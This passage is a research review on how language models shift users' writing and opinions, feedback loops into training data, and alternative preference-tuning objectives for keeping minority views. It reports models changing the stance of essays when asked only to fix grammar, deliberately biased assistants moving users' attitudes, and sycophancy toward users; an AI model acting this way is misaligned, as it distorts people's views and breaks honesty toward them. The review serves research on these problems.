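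An essay written with a model can take a position that its author wouldn't have taken alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. About half of those 55 had the model generate much of the essay. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the position of each essay, and the share that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of those who wrote alone had been neutral, about 51% of heavy users would have been.

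The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been the most likely to let it write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with the control group would avoid this problem. If light users were neutral about as often as the control group, that comparison would show an increase of only about a third.

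Heavy users also reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was with theirs. People may therefore not be dissatisfied enough to correct an essay that has drifted from their views.

The second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions changed the essays slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed them more, mostly in the same direction, and often made them more favourable to self-driving cars. A model could alter an argument even when asked to fix only the grammar. One student had written that America wasn't ready "since the perks do not outweigh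 the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite.

Much of the evidence for a common direction comes from two-dimensional plots of embeddings, which can mislead, as they did with the metaphors about time. The examples are stronger evidence. Sourati and colleagues concluded that rewriting preserves meaning, based on embedding similarities that were above 0.95 in 87% of cases. The examples also cast doubt on that conclusion, because an edit that reverses one reason changes only a few words and could easily score that high.

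Abdulhai and colleagues also found a difference in expert judgements. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classed as human-written and one that it classed as machine-written. The machine-written reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. The papers' quality can't explain the gap, because each pair of reviews concerned the same paper, but reviewers who hand the work to a model might be more lenient anyway.

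### Opinions people hold

A neutral essay doesn't make its author neutral. To find out whether opinions change, researchers have to ask people directly, and to find out whether opinions converge, they have to look at the spread as well as the average. Suppose each person's opinion $x$ moves a fraction $k$ of the way towards the model's position $m$:

$$x' = x + k(m - x)$$

The standard deviation of opinions is then multiplied by $1-k$, so moving everyone a tenth of the way reduces the spread by 10%. If everyone moves half a point towards support, the average changes but the spread stays the same. If the model pushes each person further in the direction they already lean, the spread grows.

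*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, in which people wrote about a social issue with an assistant whose suggested completions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Because the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, the experiments show that a slanted assistant can change attitudes but don't show whether ordinary assistants do.

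Interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest why people may not resist an AI assistant's influence. Several participants said that accepting suggestions had taken their writing in a direction they hadn't intended, but they felt in control because they could always edit the text. However, one participant who disagreed with the assistant's stance found its suggestions annoying. This influence may therefore be weakest on people whose views are furthest from the model's, who would have to change their views most for opinions to converge.

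The largest test with ordinary chatbots found no convergence. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models. Three quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics and the rest talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, opinions on the discussed topics moved by an average of 0.94 to 1.30 points on a 0–10 scale, depending on the set of questions. Some of that movement is people answering inconsistently when asked twice. But the average shifts went in similar directions to those in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discussed the same proposals with one another and with experts. The travel group showed no such pattern.

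The six models did not differ significantly in their overall effect on opinion, but this isn't strong evidence that rival products are producing a single public view, because opinions did not move closer together. The standard deviation rose slightly after the chatbot conversations, by 0.10 to 0.11 points, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in the polls but not after the conversations. The rise in spread wasn't significantly different from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that the conversations did not reduce disagreement than that they increased it.

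Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a model that agrees with each user wouldn't pull users towards one another. A small experiment with 83 participants gives this idea some support. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for one that reinforced their view and 31% for a balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant.

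Speech seems to affect people's opinions much as text does. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that voice conversations shifted people's opinions relative to a control group, even when the model had no instructions to persuade. It also found that the direction and size of the shift depended on the stance.

Most of these experiments measured opinions right after the interaction, so we can't tell from them whether the shifts last. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Costello and others, who found that belief in conspiracy theories fell durably after conversations with a model, but that model was used to argue against a specific false belief. Everyday use involves many short conversations over months, and small shifts could add up, fade or cancel out over that time. None of these experiments compared base models with tuned ones either.

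### From users back to training data

If users become more alike, their writing and ratings could make the next model more uniform, and that model could make its users even more alike. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes three parts of this process: models' own output enters the training data, alignment narrows the range of concepts, and speakers pick up the models' vocabulary.

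Parts of the loop are already visible. The essays in Padmakumar and He's experiment contained a good deal of model-written text, and anyone who published such essays would add that text to future training data, even if their own opinions had not changed. Developers also feed model output back into training without involving users when they train on other models' answers, as they did for Olmo 3. Researchers have not observed the full loop, in which a model shifts its users' views, a later model learns the shifted views, and users then shift again.

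Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out mathematically when such a feedback loop would trap people in a false belief. In their model, one AI and $N-1$ people estimate the same unknown quantity, and each person keeps collecting noisy measurements of it. In every round, the AI combines everyone's beliefs and outputs the result, which each person then combines with their own measurements. The AI gives weight $\lambda_1$ to each person's stated confidence, and each person gives weight $\lambda_2$ to the AI's.

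The trouble is that people treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. They count the same evidence twice, report back with more confidence than they should have, and the AI then announces that excess confidence to everyone. Confidence that starts with the AI reaches $N-1$ people, each of whom scales it by $\lambda_2$ and returns it scaled by $\lambda_1$, so one round trip multiplies it by

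$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this number is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth. If the number is 1 or below, the group reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1.

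With a billion users, staying under the threshold looks almost impossible unless $\lambda_1$ falls as the number of users grows. If the AI averages its users' views, each person's weight is $1/(N-1)$ and the product is $\lambda_2$. False beliefs then become permanent only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to put less trust in each individual as a group grows. The model also assumes that the question has one right answer, and below the threshold everyone ends up agreeing on it. It therefore explains how a shared belief could be wrong, but is of little use for judging whether reasonable differences of opinion survive.

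Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano played users and another copy played a trusted authority that summarised their views. On each of four contested topics, the simulated users drifted towards one extreme. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which also used models to play people, found that a neutral chatbot pulled groups towards the middle. The simulations differ on where opinions end up, and neither reliably shows how fast real people would converge, because tuned models playing members of a group tend to vary too little to begin with.

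A model that many people use could also make their opinions more alike without being retrained. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) considers a model that edits the messages people send one another. If the same model edits messages for many members of a social network, a slight bias in its edits can grow as the messages spread.

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion that users mentioned. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5's. The trend turned downward after each of the three version changes they could study, as expected under the hypothesis if each new version has learned from more recent users. When they followed individual heavy users,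 the effect was negative on all six measures of variety but statistically significant on only two.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The measure records which subjects people bring up but not what they think about them, so two users on opposite sides of the abortion debate could look the same. The data also don't show whether the new versions had learned anything from users whose views had narrowed. Qiu and colleagues propose a better test, using a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for a randomly chosen group of users. They note that AI companies could run such experiments on a much larger scale.

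## Proposals that change the training objective

Standard preference tuning maximises an average score, so it can train a model to give one answer almost every time even if only a modest majority of people prefer it. Researchers have proposed several replacement objectives for developers who want to keep other answers. These differ mainly in how often the model would give an answer that only a minority prefers.

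Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A, 20% prefer answer B, and both are acceptable. A developer could preserve B by having the model give it in 20% of replies, matching its share of supporters. The developer could instead guarantee B a minimum share, such as 10%, however few people prefer it. Or the developer could give the two groups equal weight despite their sizes, which would raise B's share to 50%.

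The table shows how often a fully trained model would give A and B under each rule, if the starting model gives both equally often. The last column shows this for a nearly even split.

| Rule | A / B when people split 80–20 | A / B when people split 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.9999% / 0.0001% | 59.9% / 40.1% |
| Proportional matching | 80% / 20% | 51% / 49% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
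| Best result for the worst-off group, symmetric utilities | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Shares that the developer fixes at 90–10 | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |

"Symmetric utilities" means that everyone gains equally from getting their own favourite. Despite its name, the maximal lottery does not share out answers when there are only two candidates, and the minority gets nothing.

### Separating variety from the starting model

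In the standard objective, β controls both how varied the model is and how closely it keeps to the starting model. Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues proposed, has a separate setting for each:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the model's entropy and $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ its cross-entropy with the starting model, the two parts of the KL penalty. Setting $\alpha=\beta$ brings back the standard objective. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the best model's odds are

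$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ leaves the population's odds unchanged, and a small $\beta$ limits the starting model's influence. Suppose the starting model gives the answer that 80% of people prefer only a tenth as often as the alternative. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the preferred answer 76% of the time, close to its 80% share. Under the standard objective with $\beta = 1$, it would give that answer only 29% of the time, because the starting model's odds would have their full effect.

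Developers can use the method without reinforcement learning by changing the DPO loss slightly:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ works like a temperature applied to complete texts instead of single words. It makes the texts' probabilities more even but keeps their ranking, so the most likely answer stays the most likely.

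Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model that they trained on HH-RLHF. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, which gave nine comparisons. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising DPO's temperature in all nine. In six, it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that discard unlikely words. This second comparison is fairer because anyone can apply those rules without retraining the model.

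Even a small increase in $\alpha$ reduced quality. In a separate test on school mathematics, raising $\alpha$ from 0.10 to 0.11 cut the success rate of single attempts at easy problems from 34% to 24%. On the hardest problems, the same change raised the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right from 49% with standard DPO to 58%. That advantage disappeared on this set of problems when one of the word-discarding rules was in use, but not on a harder set.

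These settings are nowhere near proportional. The varied sample stories that Slocum and colleagues print come from $\alpha = 0.2$, at which an 80–20 preference still becomes 99.9%. They got their best results well short of $\alpha = 1$. The formula suggests a reason besides rater noise. Raising $\alpha$ also flattens the starting model's probabilities, so it favors fluent text over garbled text less strongly. If the starting model finds a garbled sentence $10^{20}$ times less likely than a fluent one, then at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ that factor shrinks to 100. The reward model has to supply the rest of the penalty on garbled text, although it wasn't trained on such text.

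Preference matching, which Xiao and others proposed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), also rewards entropy. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, credit that work with showing how RLHF can lead to "preference collapse", the overuse of the top-scoring answer. The simplest way to match preferences is to set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ in the objective above. The best model is then

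$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

which reproduces the population's choices exactly if the Bradley-Terry formula describes them.

If the formula doesn't describe people's preferences, a model that matches the fitted rewards won't match those preferences. In the earlier novel-writing example, 51% of people ranked the blunt answer first, 49% the balanced one, and nobody the disclaimer. A model that matched the fitted rewards would give the blunt answer 29% of the time, the balanced one 58% and the disclaimer 13%. Its answers would be more varied than those of a model with standard training, but part of the added variety would be the disclaimer, which everyone likes less than the balanced answer.

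### Working out the shares from comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, skip the single score and estimate directly how many people rank each answer first. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues calculate that limit for each answer,

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

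and train the model to give each answer in proportion to its limit:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the novel-writing example, the limits are 0.51 for the blunt answer, 0.49 for the balanced one and 0 for the disclaimer. They add up to 1, so the model's shares match people's first choices exactly.

The match isn't always this close. In the earlier example, the public is one third traditional, one third balanced and one third secular, and everyone prefers answers close to their own position. The balanced answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with either of the others, so its lowest win rate is two thirds and theirs is one third. The model therefore gives the balanced answer half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, instead of a third each. In general, every answer gets at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proportional share, which here is 75%. A developer can calculate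 this guarantee from the comparisons alone.

Kim and colleagues prove that the rule has four properties, which they call axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** an answer's share never falls because people rank it higher.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favours the preferred one.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each group's favourite gets at least some fraction of the group's share of the population.
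- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its preferences can push its favourite only up to a limit that depends on the group's size.

The last limit is loose, since a group of 20% could in principle reach 60%. But lying can also hurt the group that lies. Under the Borda count, the 51% who like the blunt answer gain by pretending to like the balanced one least. Here, the same lie raises the disclaimer's limit from 0 to 0.49 and lowers the blunt answer's share from 51% to 34%.

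Standard RLHF without a KL penalty fails the last two axioms because it can put all the probability on one answer. Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can both guarantee every group a fraction of its share and always choose the Condorcet winner, since choosing that winner means giving it 100% of the probability, which leaves nothing for groups that prefer other answers. Their method also has a setting that moves the model from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

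No method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee perfect proportionality. Suppose half of all people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison comes out 50–50, and nobody ranks B first. If instead half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every comparison is again 50–50, but half of all people rank B first. The comparison data are identical in both cases, so the trained model must be too. With ten candidate answers, no such method can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share.

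Kim and colleagues found a trade-off between proportionality and average approval in tests using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A recommendation from standard RLHF beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but some people's favourites had no chance of being recommended. The proportional rule gave every favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, but its recommendation won only 60% of the time. A lower win rate is expected, because win rate measures average approval, which the proportional rule is designed not to maximise.

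The results for language models are much weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented preferences among ten colours. The worst-served colour got 9% of its proportional share, compared with practically nothing under DPO. They also tested ordinary instructions, using GPT-4.1 to supply the preferences of simulated groups. The worst-served group got 50% of its share when the groups differed over style, compared with 38% under DPO, and 14% when they differed over the level of expertise, compared with 13% under DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute some of this to noise in how GPT-4.1 sorted the answers, and they call the experiments initial evidence.

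*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, 2025) proposes fitting several reward models to the same comparisons. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues say the developer fits a small ensemble whose combined choices match the observed split on each pair. If the split is 80–20 in favour of A over B, a reward model that prefers A could have a weight of 0.8 and another that prefers B a weight of 0.2. The developer then uses each reward model to train a separate version of the language model. Drawing a version at random according to the weights gives A 80% of the time.

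Unlike a single score, an ensemble can represent a cycle of majority preferences, with one reward model for each ranking in the cycle. The design also seems well suited to handling noise, because the developer can optimise each version hard to remove errors and still get variety from the differences between versions. That works only if the reward models have learned real disagreements rather than rater mistakes. A small ensemble probably helps, but anonymous comparisons don't show whether the reward models correspond to real groups of people.

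### Equal weight for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, which Chakraborty and others published in 2024, was an early proposal to drop average approval as the training objective. Kim and colleagues describe it as maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. Suppose one group prefers answer A and another prefers B, and each person gains 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other. If the model gives A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, A's supporters gain $q$ on average and B's gain $1-q$. The smaller of these is largest at $q = 0.5$, whatever the size of the groups, so even a minority of 1% would get its preferred answer half the time.

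The result changes if one group minds the other's answer less. Suppose A's supporters, the 80% majority, get half as much benefit from B as from A, while B's supporters get nothing from A. The two groups are then equally satisfied when the model gives A a third of the time, so the majority sees its favourite less often than the minority sees its own. That may be fair, since the majority loses less from each unwanted answer. But the developer has to know how strongly each group feels on a common scale, and can't learn that from anonymous votes.

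The developer also has to know who belongs to which group. If the records show only where raters live, and people in every region split 80–20 in favor of A, then every region's average satisfaction is highest when the model always gives A, so the method gives the minority nothing. Kim and colleagues' main criticism of such work is that developers rarely have labels for the groups that matter. Their own method avoids labels by treating everyone with the same first choice as a group, but it has to estimate the groups' sizes from data that can't fully determine them. It also ignores second choices, so an answer that nobody ranks first may not be guaranteed any share, even if everybody would be content with it.

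### Lotteries and games between models

A maximal lottery is a voting rule that selects a random mix of answers. The mix must be one that no other mix beats: if someone draws one answer from each, people should prefer the other mix's answer no more than half the time. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use it to judge a contest between two versions of the language model. The goal is

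$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent, and in practice the model learns by playing against earlier versions of itself. No step gives an answer a score of its own, so the method can handle majority cycles.

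If there is a Condorcet winner, an answer W that a majority prefers to each rival, the solution is to play W every time, because an opponent who always plays W beats any mix that contains another answer. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, every answer loses to some other answer. An opponent could then beat a model that always gave the same answer, so the solution must be a mix. Liu and colleagues prove both results. They also show that a mix must contain at least three answers, because with two, an opponent could always play the one that the majority prefers.

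Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, demonstrated both cases with Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They simulated people choosing a favourite colour. In one population, 40% ranked the colours red, green, blue, and 60% ranked them blue, red, green. Standard RLHF made the model answer "red" nearly every time, since red has the highest Borda score, while a method based on maximal lotteries made it answer "blue" nearly every time. In a population whose preferences formed a cycle, the model settled on one arbitrary colour under standard RLHF, but gave each colour about a third of the time under the lottery method.

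Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the first result as a success because blue was the majority's first choice. But the 40% who liked red best were worse off. They got their favourite under standard RLHF but almost never under the lottery, even though red was everyone else's second choice.

Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about minorities. They prove that if each rater's ranking is independent and random, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of candidate answers, $n$, grows. The chance falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three raters, and to $1/n$ with any even number of raters from four up. A language model can write an enormous number of answers, so by this reasoning the solution would nearly always be a mix.

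This result depends largely on the assumption that rankings are random, but real raters share many tastes. Liu and colleagues also show that there is always a Condorcet winner when raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Even without a single winner, the mix may not contain different views. Suppose 60% of people prefer every essay in favour of compulsory voting to every essay against it. Majority preferences among the supportive essays could still form cycles because of differences in style, so there might be no single winner. But another theorem by Liu and colleagues implies that the mix would then contain only supportive essays, worded differently.

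There is a stronger case that Nash learning serves people well on average. According to Halpern and colleagues, maximal lotteries come as close as possible to the minimum distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable, and this guarantee still holds with a KL penalty.

The penalty also makes the all-or-nothing result in the table less extreme. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, Nash learning would give the answer preferred by 80% of people about 95% of the time, as would IPO, which also uses win rates. In this case, the starting model keeps the minority's answer from disappearing.

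### Scores that include disagreement

Distributional preference learning changes the reward model instead of the rule for choosing answers. In the simpler version that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested, the reward model gives each answer an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

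where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that raters disagree about for reasons the text doesn't show should get a large spread.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained the reward model without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict between the instructions.

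They then used the spread to make the scores cautious, replacing each answer's average score with the 1st percentile of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a second version of the reward model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time with average scores and 13% of the time with cautious ones. The model still judged helpfulness on harmless prompts as accurately as before.

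Cautious scoring is a clear improvement for safety, but it works by penalising answers that people dispute. Suppose a bold answer has an average score of 1 and a spread of 1, while a bland one has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.2. Their scores at the bottom 1% are about −1.3 and −0.5, so the bland answer ranks higher even though people like it much less on average. Used on stories or political questions, cautious scoring would probably make answers more alike than standard RLHF does, though Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't test it on either.

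A developer could also use the spread for the opposite purpose, to find prompts that divide people and need more varied answers. It would be an imperfect guide, because careless rating also widens the spread.

### Shares set by the developer

All the rules so far take the shares, or the winner, from people's preferences. In stance-distribution matching, the developer decides how often each perspective should appear. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, keep the standard objective and add a penalty for missing the target. In the notation used here (theirs inverts both weights), the model maximises

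$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

where $q$ is the target distribution over perspectives, $p_\pi$ is the model's actual distribution, and $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch costs. If each answer expresses one perspective, the best model's shares are

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}$$

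Here $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$ is the share that perspective $s$ would have under standard training. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of different answers are the same as under standard training. Only the frequency of each perspective changes, so the model can still learn to argue each one well.

The penalty has to be strong to have much effect. In the 80–20 population, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a target of 50–50, the model gives the majority's view 99.9% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$, 78% at $\lambda = 1$, and 53% at $\lambda = 10$. But a fixed penalty does stop the minority's view from vanishing, as it would under standard training, if the developer reduces $\beta$ to almost nothing. With $\lambda = 1$, the minority's view still appears in at least 20% of the answers.

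In practice, one language model judges which prompts involve the disputed value, and another places each answer on a scale between two opposing positions. Dierking and colleagues then pool these ratings across the relevant prompts and compare them with the target. They do this partly to save computation, since estimating each prompt separately would need many samples. They also argue that the mix of perspectives across many prompts matters more in use than whether the model changes its mind when someone repeats a question.

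Pooling weakens the guarantee considerably. A model could meet a 50–50 target between individualist and collectivist answers by always taking the individualist side on careers and the collectivist side on family. Everyone who asked about careers would then get the same advice, and people who prefer the less common answer to a particular question would be no better off.

The tests so far are preliminary. Dierking and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two settings, each rewarding one side of one cultural value and setting a target for a different value. In both, the model moved strongly towards the rewarded side and closer to its target on the other value. They didn't test the harder case, in which the reward and the target conflict on the same question.

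A developer that chooses the target could give a view it favours 90% of the answers, whatever the public thinks. Dierking and colleagues leave open how developers should choose targets. However, the other objectives also involve choices of this kind. Someone has to select the raters, the candidate answers and the value of β, and these settings can unintentionally determine which view a model expresses. Publishing the target would at least let outsiders compare it with opinion polls and object. But that isn't enough on its own, because the judging models determine which prompts count and what position each answer takes.

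### One view at random

A proportional model treats the population fairly, but the answer each user gets depends partly on chance. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. A model that always gives A satisfies 80% of people. A proportional model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, which satisfies 68% of people on average. A model that gives each answer half the time satisfies 50%. For people who ask only once, a proportional model is therefore worse on average than one that follows the majority, and it still disappoints B's supporters four times out of five.

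The comparison changes when people can ask again. In five attempts, a proportional model has a 67% chance of giving B at least once and is almost certain to give A at least once. Under standard training at $\beta = 0.1$, the chance of seeing B in five attempts is about five in a million. Someone who wants story ideas can discard four and keep the fifth, so the randomness does little harm in creative work. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that sampling from an ensemble preserves the population's variety over repeated use and stops a model from recycling a few high-scoring answers.

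The objection is stronger for contested questions. Someone who asks such a question once is better served by an answer that sets out both positions, and none of these objectives would produce that answer unless raters or developers already favoured it.

Proportional matching also reproduces raters' mistakes, so a developer would have to avoid using it on questions with one right answer. Stance-distribution matching can exclude those questions with its relevance judge, but Soft Preference Learning applies the same $\alpha$ to every prompt.

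All these methods also need varied candidate answers, so if supervised fine-tuning has already made the model's answers more alike, the developer would first have to generate more varied ones.

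## Proposals that change what each user is shown

A uniform default does little harm if users can easily get something else. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products by default but switches once it learns that the user is vegan. If assistants did this reliably, developers could keep the default and focus on making other answers easy to get. Users would need to know what to ask for, and tuned models would need to be able to provide it.

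### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can be pluralistic. A model with Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of ideas the public finds acceptable), sets out all the reasonable views in one answer. A steerable model answers from whatever point of view the user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as members of a chosen population would. Proportional matching is meant to achieve this, and so is stance-distribution matching if the developer takes the target from a poll.

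The first two aims matter more to someone who asks a question once, because they see only one answer and not the spread of answers. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer would cover three positions: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep the current access for cars. If the user asked for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, a steerable model would reason from that priority throughout and might well recommend exemptions.

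A good Overton answer includes every view that people actually hold. A steered answer should represent one view faithfully, and an answer that changes when the user names a view could still be a stereotype of that view. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels such as a nationality can hide differences among the views of the people they cover.

### Putting several views in one answer

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the range of views current models' answers cover. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and counted an answer as covering a group's view if the group's members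 rated it at least 4 on average.

Participants fell into six groups by their views on gun control. About 61% were in a group that wanted stricter laws, and about 5% were in one that wanted some regulation but affirmed gun rights. An answer that covered only those two views would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each view were weighted by its share of participants, the same answer would score 0.66.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted measure. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight answers covered it raised the score to only 0.69. On the weighted measure, the models averaged 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 an answer would get by satisfying only the largest group on each question.

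Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, which would make the threshold harder to reach. The wording of the rating question may also lower scores. Someone who firmly supports stricter gun laws might give a fair survey of all six views a 3, because most of the arguments in it are for other views. Low scores therefore don't prove that the answers left views out.

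In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to give multi-view answers without being asked. They started from a public dataset of social situations, each with several perspectives on it, then removed duplicates and made sure that every situation had at least five distinct perspectives. Supervised fine-tuning on about 16,000 examples taught the models to list perspectives and then summarise them. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward based mainly on two fractions:

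$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference perspectives matched}}{\text{reference perspectives}}, \qquad r_{\text{uniq}} = \frac{\text{distinct perspectives listed}}{\text{perspectives listed}}$$

A separate network judges whether two perspectives match, and each perspective the model lists can match only one perspective in the dataset. Suppose the dataset has eight perspectives on a situation and the model lists six. Five match different perspectives in the dataset, and the sixth repeats one of those five. Coverage is then 5/8 and uniqueness 5/6. Coverage carries five times the weight of uniqueness, but when Fu and colleagues left uniqueness out, the answers kept getting longer as the model padded its list to get more matches.

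The researchers scored how strongly each answer implied the reference perspectives on held-out situations. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.3 out of 100 when the prompt asked for many perspectives, and 47.2 after training, without such a prompt. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the prompt. The trained model had an advantage on this test because its training references came from the same dataset. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with a Gemini model as the judge, training raised the Qwen model's score from 0.337 to 0.428, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better at 0.441. So the training works, but a user with access to a stronger model can get about the same result by asking for many perspectives.

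The method still maximises a single score, but this does less damage here because the highest-scoring answer contains several views. Users still see those views even if the model always gives that answer.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

Critics can object that everyone still gets the same summary of views. If a model always describes the same five positions on car-free streets, with the same argument for each, its users may all learn the same version of the debate and overlook whatever it leaves out. This is still less uniform than giving everyone one conclusion, because users can choose different positions.

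Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to include. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. By the second test alone, a popular misconception about vaccines would qualify. They allow for extra restrictions, such as safety rules, and acknowledge that a badly chosen range of answers could produce false balance. As one remedy, they suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that current models do this poorly.

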